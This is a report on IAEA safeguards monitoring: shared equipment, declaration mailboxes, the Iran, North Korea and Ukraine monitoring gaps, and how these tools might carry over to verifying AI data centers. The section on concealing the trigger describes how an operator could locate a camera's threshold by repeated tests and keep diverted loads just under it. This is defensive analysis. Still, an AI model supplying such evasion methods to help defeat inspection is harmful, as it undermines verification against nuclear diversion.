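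The same applies to an IAEA instrument that sends its readings across the plant without encryption. Tolk and Zendel say the IAEA should treat all such data as already shared.

### The safeguards mailbox and automatic release

For the rule to work, both sides need proof of when the operator made the declaration and what it contained. The safeguards mailbox accepts signed and encrypted declarations as email attachments. The State authority and the IAEA choose a certificate authority that both trust. The State needs only ordinary commercial software, and nobody has to install IAEA equipment. The State can also check the IAEA's signature on replies.

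In 2009 the IAEA introduced an automated system that connects the declaration to the release of shared data. According to the IAEA handbook, it works as follows:

1. The operator or State authority submits an encrypted declaration electronically.
2. The system decrypts it and checks the keys, the configuration and the quality of the data.
3. If the declaration passes, the system starts transferring the relevant data for that facility to the State or regional authority.

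The IAEA has also demonstrated sending the shared data directly to a State's server through a one-way VPN tunnel. The one-way design presumably prevents the State from using the connection to reach the IAEA's computers.

None of these checks establishes that the declaration is true. A false declaration in the correct format also triggers the release, but by then the operator has committed to it. If the operator later corrects it, the IAEA needs to see both versions and know which came first. Without time-stamped declarations, the operator could submit a rough first version, collect the readings and then quietly replace the declaration.

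Automatic release also benefits the State, because no IAEA official can delay it by failing to act on a request. The system applies the same test to every declaration and transfers the data soon after the declaration arrives. In some arrangements, though, the IAEA gets all the data and the State authority gets only a subset.

The IAEA also uses mailbox reporting schemes where it shares no data. The operator regularly submits inventory changes, operating records and production schedules, and inspectors may arrive at short notice to check them. The plant keeps each item for an agreed retention period before moving it, so inspectors have time to get there.

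Suppose a fuel plant declares 100 finished items on Tuesday and holds them until Friday, and 20 of them are noticeably short of material. If inspectors arrive on Thursday and measure ten items chosen at random, they have about a 90% chance of picking at least one short item. If the operator could write the list after learning which ten they had picked, he could describe those ten accurately and conceal any shortages in the rest. The mailbox prevents this by fixing the list before the operator knows whether inspectors are coming.

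The IAEA warns that the volume of information in such schemes can become difficult for both sides to manage, and advises them to agree in advance on what the operator will submit. It also recommends keeping telephone and fax as a backup. Without one, a network failure would leave a gap in the declarations, and an honest operator couldn't easily show from the record that the delay wasn't deliberate.

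### Concealing the trigger

Some cameras take extra pictures when another sensor, such as a motion detector or a radiation monitor at a doorway, sends them a signal. If the operator or State sharing the equipment can see that signal, it can find out how much movement or radiation triggers the camera.

Suppose the monitor has a threshold somewhere between 0 and 1,000 units. The operator carries a source of 500 units through the doorway and checks whether the camera responds. If it does, he tries 250 next, and if it doesn't, he tries 750. Each test halves the remaining range, so ten tests locate the threshold to within about one unit, and all of them might look like routine work. He can then divide the material into loads just too small to trigger a picture.

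Tolk and Zendel therefore require the IAEA to disguise the trigger signal. Encryption alone doesn't hide that a message was sent, so the sensor could send an encrypted message of the same length every second, containing either "take a picture" or "do nothing". An observer would see the same traffic whether or not the sensor had triggered the camera.

The camera could still give the secret away through its electromagnetic emissions, a visible lamp or a change in power consumption.

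Sharing the pictures creates another problem, because their timestamps show when the camera was triggered. The IAEA could release only the pictures taken on the regular schedule, or it could mix the triggered ones with others taken at random times. Either way, the partner would get less information than it might expect from a shared camera.

### Arrangements in Europe, Japan and South America

The public record of joint use contains plenty of friction but doesn't appear to contain a formal dispute over shared equipment in any of the three cases below. Such disputes could have occurred without becoming public, because the IAEA and its partners don't usually publish their arrangements or disagreements.

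| Partners | Who owns the equipment | Who sees the data | Friction on the public record | How the parties dealt with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Euratom and the IAEA | Either inspectorate | Both inspectorates | Duplicated inspection work | A partnership agreed in 1992 |
| Japan and the IAEA | The IAEA, the State inspectorate or the operator, depending on the device | The inspectorates, and the operator for its own systems | Authenticating the operator's signals, and long construction delays | A joint technical committee and long negotiation |
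| ABACC and the IAEA | Either agency | Both agencies | What inspectors could see at a Brazilian plant, not shared equipment | A negotiated compromise on access |

#### Euratom

Euratom has its own inspectors and legal duties, so both Euratom and the IAEA inspect plants in most European Union countries. The two organisations often repeated each other's work before they coordinated more closely. In 1992 they agreed on the New Partnership Approach, under which they would share tasks and instruments while each drew its own conclusions. Under its working principle of "one job, one person", an IAEA inspector didn't need to repeat a detector reading that a Euratom inspector had already taken, though the IAEA could still check a sample of the work.

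Equipment passes in both directions between the IAEA and Euratom. The IAEA handbook lists two camera systems that Euratom developed and the IAEA also uses, including a multi-camera system designed for joint use. Euratom also does much of its own research on unattended instruments, seals and laser scanning. Schwalbach, Schoop and colleagues (2015) report that Euratom shares most of the results with the IAEA or offers to do so.

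By 2014 Euratom and the IAEA had a joint remote monitoring network, and the programme of that year's IAEA symposium lists a talk by Johan Stronkhorst on the network's security plan. The two inspectorates may have similar or identical equipment cabinets in the same plant, so the IAEA recommends labelling them.

Sharing with Euratom is probably less risky than sharing with an operator, because Euratom also wants to catch an operator who diverts material. But Euratom is part of the European Union, whose member States the IAEA inspects, so the IAEA's conclusions would lose much of their value if Euratom could alter the evidence. The 2006 policy covers joint use with any external party, including Euratom.

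#### Rokkasho and J-MOX

Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL) owns a large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho. Discussions about safeguards there began in 1988, when no model existed for safeguarding a plant of that size. *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* describes how the IAEA, Japan and JNFL studied whether inspectors could use the operator's instruments by splitting the instruments' signals. As with EDAS, the operator would keep the original signal and the inspectorate would receive an authenticated copy.

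One of the shared systems at Rokkasho is the Plutonium Inventory Measurement System, a network of neutron detectors. It covers the part of the plant where microwave heating turns a solution of plutonium and uranium into mixed-oxide (MOX) powder. According to *An improvement of maintainability and reliability for Safeguards equipment in RRP*, the system is used for both material accountancy and the inspectorates' inspections. Accountancy is the job of the operator, JNFL, so the system appears to belong to JNFL, which would then see the readings in its normal work.

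The detectors connect to a hub that powers them, collects the data and converts the signals. The operator and the inspectorates share the network to avoid buying a second one, but this means they depend on the same components. If the hub fails, both could lose their readings at once.

Rokkasho has an on-site laboratory for safeguards samples because the plant produces too many to send elsewhere in time. If that laboratory couldn't operate, the inspectorates would need a replacement nearby, and *Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* proposes using the analytical laboratory of JNFL, the plant's operator. Samples meant to check the operator's accounts would then be analyzed in the operator's own laboratory, and the paper describes authenticating the samples and the analytical procedures as a challenge. A technician with access to both the operator's and the inspectorates'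 samples could, for example, swap one vial for another. The inspectorates would have to watch or seal their samples from collection until the result came out.

The partners made progress through very long discussions. *Collaboration between IAEA Japan State Authorities and JNFL* attributes the agreement on safeguards at Rokkasho to close collaboration among all three. Ehinger and Johnson are more candid about the difficulty, warning that a State and an operator must commit to a long negotiation and that the IAEA's staff changes continually. So an engineer at JNFL might have to explain the same choice to several successive IAEA colleagues.

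JNFL is also building J-MOX, a plant on the same site that will turn the MOX powder into fuel. *J-MOX Project*, by Chew, Emmer and colleagues, describes the planned equipment, which includes more than 20 unattended measurement systems and more than 50 cameras. The IAEA, the Japan Safeguards Office and JNFL have divided the systems among them, and each develops and maintains its own with its own contractors. All the shared equipment has to meet the IAEA's joint-use requirements.

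A joint technical committee, set up in early 2006, coordinates these efforts. It reviews and approves the requirements, conceptual design, test plans and test results before a shared system moves to the next stage. It normally meets twice a year, and since 2023 the partners have also held video meetings every two weeks. This procedure is slow, but it lets the IAEA object before a contractor builds the wrong system.

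The most difficult system seems to be one that measures plutonium left behind in gloveboxes, the closed cabinets in which workers handle the material through built-in gloves. JNFL owns the system, and Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, is developing it under contract to JNFL. The IAEA has to determine how to split the signals securely and authenticate its copy so that it can draw its own conclusions. It has asked the United States for help in working with Los Alamos on the joint-use method.

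This is efficient, because the people who know the detectors best can help find a way to share them. It also means the same laboratory works for the operator and advises the inspectorate, so the IAEA would be wise to have someone else do the vulnerability assessment.

Delays have caused more ordinary problems. Construction of J-MOX began in 2010 and stopped after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and work on the main building didn't resume until September 2022. Nobody may install the IAEA's equipment until Japan's nuclear regulator completes its safety reviews. The regulator includes the Japan Safeguards Office, so it is the IAEA's partner in developing the equipment and also decides when the IAEA can install it.

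The IAEA bears part of the cost if construction of J-MOX is delayed, although it doesn't control the schedule. Chew and colleagues note that the IAEA based its original cost estimate on a start in 2012. During a delay, equipment can deteriorate in storage and software can become outdated before the plant makes any fuel. The IAEA can send cameras to other plants and buy new ones later, but equipment designed for J-MOX is harder to reuse.

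#### ABACC

Argentina and Brazil created ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, in 1991. Its Argentine inspectors check Brazilian plants, and its Brazilian inspectors check Argentine ones. Later that year, the two countries signed an agreement with ABACC and the IAEA. It requires the two agencies to avoid unnecessary duplication while reaching independent conclusions. The agencies share some cameras, seals and measuring instruments.

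ABACC has a stronger reason than most State authorities to report a violation, since each country's inspectors monitor a former rival. The IAEA still can't assume that the two countries would never conceal something together.

The best-known dispute in the region was about access. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its enrichment plant in Resende, saying it needed to protect their design. The two sides agreed later that year to give the inspectors more access but keep the centrifuges hidden. Jointly owned cameras or shared data would not have settled the dispute, because Brazil objected to any outsider seeing the machines.

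### "Why don't you trust us?"

The restrictions irritate even partners who fully intend to cooperate. They may have paid for the instrument, but they can't open it, update it or read it when they like. According to Tolk and Zendel, these partners ask the IAEA, "Why don't you trust us?" The answer, as the previous section explained, is that such trust would often let them change the equipment or the data.

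The complaint has some force, because a State authority that has worked with the IAEA for decades has given it much more evidence of good faith than a State that has just signed its first agreement, yet the same rules apply to both. But the IAEA also has to persuade other governments that its conclusions are sound. If it relaxed the rules for Japan or Euratom because it knew them well, a government with a worse record could demand the same treatment, and the IAEA would have to say publicly why it refused. Treating every State with the same suspicion avoids this problem and is less insulting, because it doesn't single anyone out.

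The rules also allow only the Director General to exempt a partner from being treated as a potential adversary. This keeps the decision away from the people who would face the most pressure, such as an inspector who gets on well with a plant manager.

Better equipment makes sharing somewhat easier. The IAEA's 2011 handbook claims that other inspectorates or States can easily share the NGSS camera "without additional security or authentication measures". This is plausible for the pictures' authenticity, because the camera signs them inside its sealed core and a partner can verify them without being able to forge them.

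But the same handbook says that the IAEA generally shouldn't give States detailed safeguards information, and that it considers data-sharing arrangements case by case. The IAEA's 2014 guidance, written after the first NGSS cameras were in use, still requires that sharing neither undermine independent verification nor make safeguards less effective. The claim therefore shouldn't be read as an exemption from the joint-use policy. The camera's design makes pictures hard to falsify, whoever owns the storage rack, but it doesn't determine when the partner should receive them or prevent the partner from noticing which parts of the hall they don't show.

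## What happens when a State withholds recordings or removes equipment?

A State that can't alter a signed picture can still withhold it or demand that the camera be removed. Iran has done both since 2021. Its case is unusually well documented because the IAEA reports on it every quarter to its Board of Governors, the 35 States that oversee the agency.

An inspectorate's records can fail it in three ways:

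- Somebody alters the data, by changing a record or by feeding the instrument a false scene or signal.
- Somebody withholds the data. The instrument recorded normally, but the inspectorate doesn't have the records.
- Monitoring ends. The instrument is off or gone, so there is no record to ask for.

Signatures and tamper-indicating enclosures are meant to expose altered data. If a State withholds data, they help only once the data is released, when inspectors can check that nobody changed the records in the meantime. They provide no information about events that no instrument recorded.

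### Iran keeps the recordings

In 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), let the IAEA monitor more than Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement does. For example, the IAEA could put cameras in workshops that make parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran reduced its compliance in stages from May 2019, and on 23 February 2021 it stopped carrying out its commitments under the deal, including the additional protocol.

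Two days earlier, Iran and the IAEA had agreed on a stopgap, which the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) calls a "temporary technical understanding". The extra equipment would keep recording and the IAEA would service it every three months, but the recordings would stay under seal in Iran. If Iran returned to the deal, the IAEA would receive them and could try to recover continuity of knowledge. According to a news agency report that SpaceWar carried in December 2021, that would happen only once the United States had lifted its sanctions.

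The arrangement gave Iran something to bargain with and the IAEA a chance to avoid a permanent gap. But the IAEA couldn't ask about unusual movements in recordings it hadn't seen, and only Iran's promise protected those recordings from destruction.

The understanding first ran for three months, and in May Iran and the IAEA extended it by one month, until 24 June. According to the IAEA (2021), Iran wrote on 28 May that it had decided not to extend the understanding but to hold off erasing the recordings for up to a month.

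After 24 June the IAEA could no longer service the equipment or replace its storage media, according to an analysis by the Institute for Science and International Security (2021). An unserviced camera records only until its storage fills up or a part fails, so recording would eventually have stopped even if nobody had touched the cameras.

On 12 September 2021, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, and Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, agreed in Tehran that inspectors could service the equipment again. The storage media would stay in Iran under both IAEA and Iranian seals, so neither side could open them without the other finding out. Later that month, the IAEA reported that its inspectors had serviced the equipment at every necessary location except a workshop in Karaj.

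### The missing recordings from Karaj

Four IAEA cameras used to monitor the Karaj workshop, which makes rotor tubes and bellows for centrifuges. An apparent sabotage attack, which Iran blames on Israel, damaged the site on 23 June 2021. Iran removed the cameras and did not let the IAEA examine them until 4 September, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*.

Inspectors then found one camera destroyed, another severely damaged and two apparently intact, as BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported. The destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing, and according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), there were no fragments of them.

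Iran's atomic energy organisation said in December that the sabotage had destroyed the recordings, according to Daily Sabah (2021). A day earlier, Grossi had told reporters that Iran hadn't yet convincingly explained what had happened to them. "We have doubts," he said. An explosion can destroy a memory card, but one would expect it to leave pieces behind. Without the card, nobody outside Iran can tell whether it showed the attack, undeclared production or nothing unusual. If the camera had been sending its pictures to Vienna, copies would have survived whatever happened in the workshop.

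On 26 September inspectors arrived at Karaj to install new cameras or confirm that production hadn't resumed, and Iran turned them away. The next day Iran argued that the agreement on "servicing" didn't cover Karaj. The IAEA replied that the agreement excluded no location. In a letter on 28 October, Iran added that its commitments under the agreement weren't legal obligations.

The same letter said that Iran's security and judicial authorities were investigating whether "terrorists" had used the IAEA's cameras to launch the attack. Iran asked the IAEA to waive the cameras' legal immunity so that investigators could examine them. Grossi "categorically" rejected the idea that the cameras had helped an attacker. He explained that the cameras are commercially available and that the IAEA verifies them on delivery and maintains continuity of knowledge over them from then on. He didn't waive the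 immunity, but he offered to let Iranian authorities inspect the cameras with IAEA inspectors present.

Just as an inspectorate wants to know whether the operator has altered a camera, Iran wanted to know whether the IAEA, or somebody in its supply chain, had put anything extra inside. Grossi's answer deals well with tampering after delivery, but less well with a function hidden in the original design, which a routine check could miss. However, the recordings were staying in Iran, so a spy would presumably have needed a separate way to get pictures out, and Iran doesn't seem to have published any evidence of one.

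The two sides settled the matter in December 2021, when the IAEA (2021) announced that it would soon install new cameras. According to The Jerusalem Post, the agreement gave Iranian security and judicial officials a sample camera and technical information to analyse on 19 December, with inspectors present. The IAEA conceded fairly little by this, because it already assumes that an adversary can get a copy of any device and practise on it.

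By then the workshop had been without cameras for about six months. The following June, the IAEA wrote that it could not rule out production there in the meantime. It could no longer recover full continuity of knowledge of Iran's rotor tubes and bellows for the period since February 2021. At best, it could check Iran's eventual declarations against the surviving recordings and other information it held.

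### Removal in 2022 and a partial return in 2023

On 8 June 2022 Iran told the IAEA to remove all monitoring equipment that went beyond its safeguards agreement. The Cipher Brief (2022) links the demand to the Board's censure of Iran. From 9 to 11 June, inspectors removed 27 cameras, a monitor that measured enrichment at Natanz and a flow meter at the Khondab heavy water plant. The demand didn't include around 40 other cameras that Iran's safeguards agreement covers, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*.

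Because the inspectors removed the equipment themselves, they could leave it on site under IAEA seals together with the recordings. The data from before 8 June still existed, though Iran continued to withhold them. From that week on, no data were recorded in the same workshops.

The IAEA became less confident that it could check Iran's declarations as the gap grew. In June, it thought it might still be able to do so if the interruption lasted no more than three to four weeks. In September, after 12 weeks, it expected "considerable challenges" even if Iran handed over every record. In November, after five months, it warned that any new baseline would take considerable time to establish and would have "a degree of uncertainty" that grew as the gap continued.

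In March 2023 Grossi and Eslami agreed in Tehran on further monitoring. In May the IAEA put cameras back in centrifuge workshops in Isfahan and installed devices at Natanz and Fordow to monitor enrichment levels. The IAEA regained little else. Iran kept the new recordings too, and the new cameras could not show what the workshops had made during the previous 11 months.

### The loss of access after June 2025

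On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations because Iran had failed to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to have been operating. In late June Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a law its parliament had passed.

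This time Iran was withholding access that its ordinary safeguards agreement requires. The most worrying gap concerns its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran held 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, of which uranium-235 makes up

440.9 × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg,

or about ten and a half significant quantities. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that the figure describes the stock on that date and isn't a current inventory. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Its timeliness goal for such material is one month, and by mid-November 2026 it had been unable to verify any of it for 17 months.

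The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, starting a new war in which nuclear facilities were also hit. In June, after a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But in August Eslami ruled out inspections of the damaged sites until a protocol for inspections under wartime conditions was approved, according to *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster.

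On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran to the United Nations Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and 8 abstentions. The finding of non-compliance still concerned the old uranium traces. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) notes that the IAEA's Statute says the Board "shall" report non-compliance, yet the Board had put off doing so three times. A binding Security Council decision needs nine votes and no veto, and Russia and China each have a veto.

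From 12 to 15 September, inspectors visited the undamaged nuclear power plant at Bushehr, the only site they inspected in Iran that quarter. The visit could not help them find the missing stock, because the reactor there runs on Russian uranium enriched to about 4.5%.

In its next report, dated 13 November, the IAEA said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News. It acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation and encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" towards the inspectors' return. It was also increasingly concerned about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there on 13 June, the day the bombing began, and the IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

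Iran had replied that discussions on monitoring could not proceed under persistent American threats to attack its nuclear facilities again. Daily Excelsior's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* also quotes Iran's "firm commitment" to resume full safeguards as soon as legal and actual conditions allow. When the Board met the following week, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". On 29 November, Eslami repeated that the IAEA could not demand inspections of attacked sites while it refused to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

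### The legal and security arguments

Iran's legal position was much stronger in 2022 than it has been since. The equipment it removed that year was for monitoring under the JCPOA, and the IAEA itself described the measures Iran had stopped in 2021 as voluntary. Iran may have broken its promise about Karaj, as the IAEA maintains, but a State doesn't violate its safeguards agreement merely by ending voluntary monitoring.

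Since June 2025 the dispute has been about the safeguards agreement itself. According to a June 2026 IAEA report quoted by Financial Express, Iran can't suspend the agreement's implementation "under any circumstances". Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access. Iran's own law is a weak defence because a State generally can't use domestic legislation to justify not carrying out a treaty.

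Iran also argues that the attacks violated international law and that the IAEA has favoured the attackers by failing to condemn them. Its foreign ministry denies any non-compliance and says that what others call non-compliance stems from the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible for the lost monitoring reverses cause and effect. The attacks explain why the monitoring gap began better than they explain why it has lasted. The bombing interrupted the inspections, but Iran decided to keep inspectors away from the bombed sites afterwards, and the four Western governments say there is "no current technical reason" why inspectors can't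 go back.

The security argument deserves more weight, because an inspector who locates 200 kg of highly enriched uranium also produces information that would help somebody plan an air strike. Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* reports that Iran accuses Grossi of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel, and regards inspections during the war as a way to gather intelligence for further attacks. Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. There seems to be no public proof that the IAEA passed anything on, and it presumably guards detailed inspection data more closely than a report to its members. But the Associated Press saw the confidential November report on the day member States received it, which can't have reassured Iran.

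Some of Iran's conditions for letting inspectors return have little to do with safety. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* reports that Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in November that inspectors could return to the damaged sites only once the war had permanently ended and Iran's conditions had been met. Iran is now bargaining with access, as it did with the recordings in 2021.

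How strongly a refusal suggests diversion depends on how likely an honest State would be to refuse. Suppose an analyst thinks, before Iran refuses inspections, that there is a 10% chance it has diverted material. She expects a State that has diverted material to refuse 95% of the time. In peacetime she might expect an honest State to refuse only 5% of the time, so a refusal would multiply the odds of diversion by 19 and raise the probability to about 68%. But if she thinks an honest State that fears another bombing would refuse 80% of the time, a refusal would multiply the odds by only 1.19 and raise the probability to about 12%.

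These figures are invented, and people who disagree about Iran would choose different ones. They illustrate how the attacks have made the refusal less informative, because a guilty State and a frightened one now behave in much the same way.

### North Korea and Ukraine

North Korea ended monitoring much more abruptly. It had frozen its plutonium production at Yongbyon under a 1994 agreement with the United States, and the IAEA verified the freeze with seals, cameras and inspectors who lived near the site. On 12 December 2002 North Korea announced that it was lifting the freeze and asked the IAEA to remove its equipment. Within two weeks North Korean staff had cut seals and disabled cameras, including those at a pond that held about 8,000 spent fuel rods. The inspectors left on 31 December, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January.

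The seals and cameras worked as designed, since North Korea's actions were obvious. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, about two months after the announcement. But the IAEA could not protect the rods. North Korea later said it had extracted their plutonium, and it tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

IAEA inspectors returned to North Korea in July 2007 under a new agreement. In September 2008 they removed their seals and cameras from the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon at North Korea's request, and in April 2009 North Korea expelled them. Since then, the IAEA has monitored Yongbyon mainly through satellite images.

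Ukraine, the host State, wanted the monitoring to continue. Russian forces seized the Chornobyl site on 24 February 2022 and the Zaporizhzhya nuclear power plant on 4 March. On 8 March the IAEA reported that it had stopped receiving data from Chornobyl, and on 9 March it reported the same for Zaporizhzhya. The Zaporizhzhya link was back within days, failed again on 30 May and returned on 12 June. Repairs at Chornobyl had to wait until Russian forces had left at the end of March and an IAEA team could travel there in late April.

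If the link fails, a camera keeps signing pictures and saving them on site as long as it has power, and the IAEA can collect them later. Chornobyl also lost outside power for several days in March, which created a risk that the batteries would run down.

| Case | What the IAEA lost | Cause | What it could still recover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iran, February 2021 to June 2022 | Use of the recordings | Iran withheld them | The recordings, if Iran releases them |
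| Karaj, June to December 2021 | About six months of recording, and one camera's stored data | Apparent sabotage, then Iran's refusal of access | The other cameras' earlier recordings |
| Iran, from June 2022 | Recording in centrifuge workshops and at the heavy water plant | Iran ended the monitoring | Iran's own production records |
| Iran, from June 2025 | Access to the bombed sites and information about the uranium | American and Israeli strikes, then Iran's refusal of access | The uranium, if inspectors can find and measure it |
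| North Korea, December 2002 | All monitoring at Yongbyon | North Korea removed seals and cameras and expelled inspectors | Very little |
| Chornobyl and Zaporizhzhya, 2022 | Transmission to Vienna | Russian military occupation | Pictures saved on site |

None of these cases seems to involve a State altering signed data, although the missing card from Karaj means nobody can be certain what happened there. One explanation is that the protections work, so a State that wants to hide something finds it easier to withhold recordings or remove cameras. Another is that a successful forgery wouldn't appear in the public record. The cases somewhat support the first explanation but can't rule out the second.

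### What the IAEA can reconstruct after a gap

If Iran released the sealed recordings from 2021 and 2022, the IAEA would still have to verify them. According to its November 2022 report, it would have to confirm the integrity, comprehensiveness and accuracy of the data by comparing them with Iran's declarations, then obtain Iran's related records and test their consistency too.

The signatures can establish the pictures' integrity, and the counters can reveal missing pictures. Accuracy is harder to establish, because someone has to work out what the pictures show and compare it with Iran's declarations. The recordings cover about 470 days. If all 27 cameras had taken a picture every ten minutes throughout, there would be about 1.8 million pictures, and the declarations to compare them with would be years old.

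The recordings from those cameras also end in June 2022. For later events, the inspectors would have to rely on what they could still measure or count. How well that works depends on what they are looking for.

Nuclear material is the easier case, because inspectors can weigh and analyse it whenever they find it. If they found all 440.9 kg of Iran's highly enriched uranium, they could be fairly confident that nobody had diverted it, even after 17 months without a camera. They would also need to know that Iran hadn't produced replacement material at a plant they had never visited. That is one reason the Isfahan plant, which inspectors haven't located, matters so much, even though Grossi said in October that there were no signs that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild its damaged facilities.

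If the inspectors found only 380 kg, the missing 61 kg would contain up to 37 kg of uranium-235, or about one and a half significant quantities. Iran might say that the bombing had scattered or buried it, and this could well be true. Inspectors could dig, take samples and compare Iran's account with the damage, but they might never be able to tell material lost in the rubble from material removed beforehand.

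Centrifuges are harder than uranium. The IAEA knows roughly how much enriched uranium Iran had before the strikes, so it knows what to look for. But if a workshop makes new rotor tubes while nobody is watching, there is no earlier figure to compare them with. Suppose the workshop can make *c* tubes a month, the gap lasts *t* months, and the State declares that it made *d* tubes. The number of undeclared tubes could then be as high as

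*u* = *ct* − *d*.

If a State can make 100 tubes a month and declares 200 for a five-month gap, up to 300 could be missing from the declaration. At the same declared rate of 40 a month, up to 720 could be missing after a year, but only 60 after one month. This is presumably why the IAEA thought in June 2022 that it could still cope with an interruption of a few weeks.

Inspectors can reduce the uncertainty with other evidence. For example, if purchase records show that the workshop received enough carbon fibre for only 250 tubes, the number of undeclared tubes can't exceed 50. But the State supplies most of those records, and it had the whole gap to prepare them.

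To set a new baseline, the IAEA makes a fresh count of everything the State presents and monitors from that day on. Suppose the new cameras show the workshop making 40 tubes a month. The same rate during the gap would match the declared 200, but the new footage cannot show that the rate was the same. The IAEA wrote in its November 2022 report that, because nobody had watched continuously, it could not exclude that activity at the declared sites had been significantly different from what it had observed before.

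A State can destroy evidence of how nuclear material was used even if the material itself remains available to inspectors. In 1994, before the freeze, North Korea unloaded the fuel from its Yongbyon reactor too fast for the IAEA to set aside selected rods for measurement, and mixed the rods together. Inspectors could still count the rods, but they needed to know where each one had been in the reactor to work out how long the fuel had been in use, and therefore whether North Korea had secretly removed an earlier load and extracted plutonium from it. Eight years of monitoring the same rods with seals and cameras could not recover their original positions.

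## Which technical features could a data-center log copy?

Writers on AI verification tend to borrow the IAEA's general approach before its engineering. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the agency's monitoring a "vital role model" and proposes a similar mix of data-center audits, identity checks on cloud customers, and tamper-resistant telemetry (status reports that chips send automatically). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites the IAEA's cameras and sensors as a precedent. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) takes a more useful approach and compares the tools one mechanism at a time.

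### Cameras, seals, entrances and signed records

The physical proposals are the simplest. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, suggests that international inspectors could visit data centers to count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras for continuous monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that the cameras would mainly be used to show whether anyone removes, adds or modifies chips, so they should point at the chips.

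Another proposal, borrowed from the START nuclear arms treaty, is to monitor entrances jointly so that no chip enters or leaves without both sides seeing it. Seals would go on the chips or their packaging. Some versions could work at the level of the data center, presumably with seals on whole racks.

Watching a data center from outside probably isn't enough, according to the draft treaty. It cites the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which monitors could weigh and scan vehicles leaving former missile plants but couldn't go inside the plants. Similar monitoring of a data center would give some clues from its power use, heat and network traffic. Reasonable assurance would probably require some combination of tamper-proof cameras, mechanisms in the chips and inspectors on site, according to the draft.

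Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the US research institute RAND, give more weight to digital measures. They describe six largely independent ways to check an operator's claims: security features in the chips, taps on the network, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The chips would use their security features to sign certificates stating which code and data produced a model, or which model produced an output. They list security cameras only as a supplement, a category for measures too limited or too easy to get around to settle any question alone.

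*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats data-center inspections as a long-term goal, to start with trial audits. It notes that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections came more than a decade after the agency was founded.

### How ready are the proposals?

Scher and Thiergart rate dozens of mechanisms. "High" feasibility means that they know of no major technological hurdle, and "medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts 20 mechanisms into four stages, from deployable now to speculative. The two sets of categories don't match exactly, but their estimates for the measures closest to IAEA practice can be put side by side:

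| Measure | Scher and Thiergart | Ansari |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspections and jointly monitored entrances | High, under 2 years for the entrances | Inspections deployable now |
| Seals, packaging and cameras that reveal tampering with chips | High, 1–5 years | – |
| Sensors for chip activity, such as power use | High, 1–3 years | Deployable now for coarse detection |
| Protected areas in chips that can attest to what they run | Medium, 1–4 years | Needs research for treaty use |
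| Chips that log samples of the model they are training | Medium, 1–5 years | Needs research |
| A security processor in a tamper-proof enclosure beside the chip | Medium, 2–5 years | Needs research |

These estimates are optimistic because Scher and Thiergart assume political will comparable to that of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also have low confidence in most of the figures. They expected a jointly monitored data center to take less than two years, but two years after they wrote, none seems to exist. This is stronger evidence of missing political will than of engineering difficulty.

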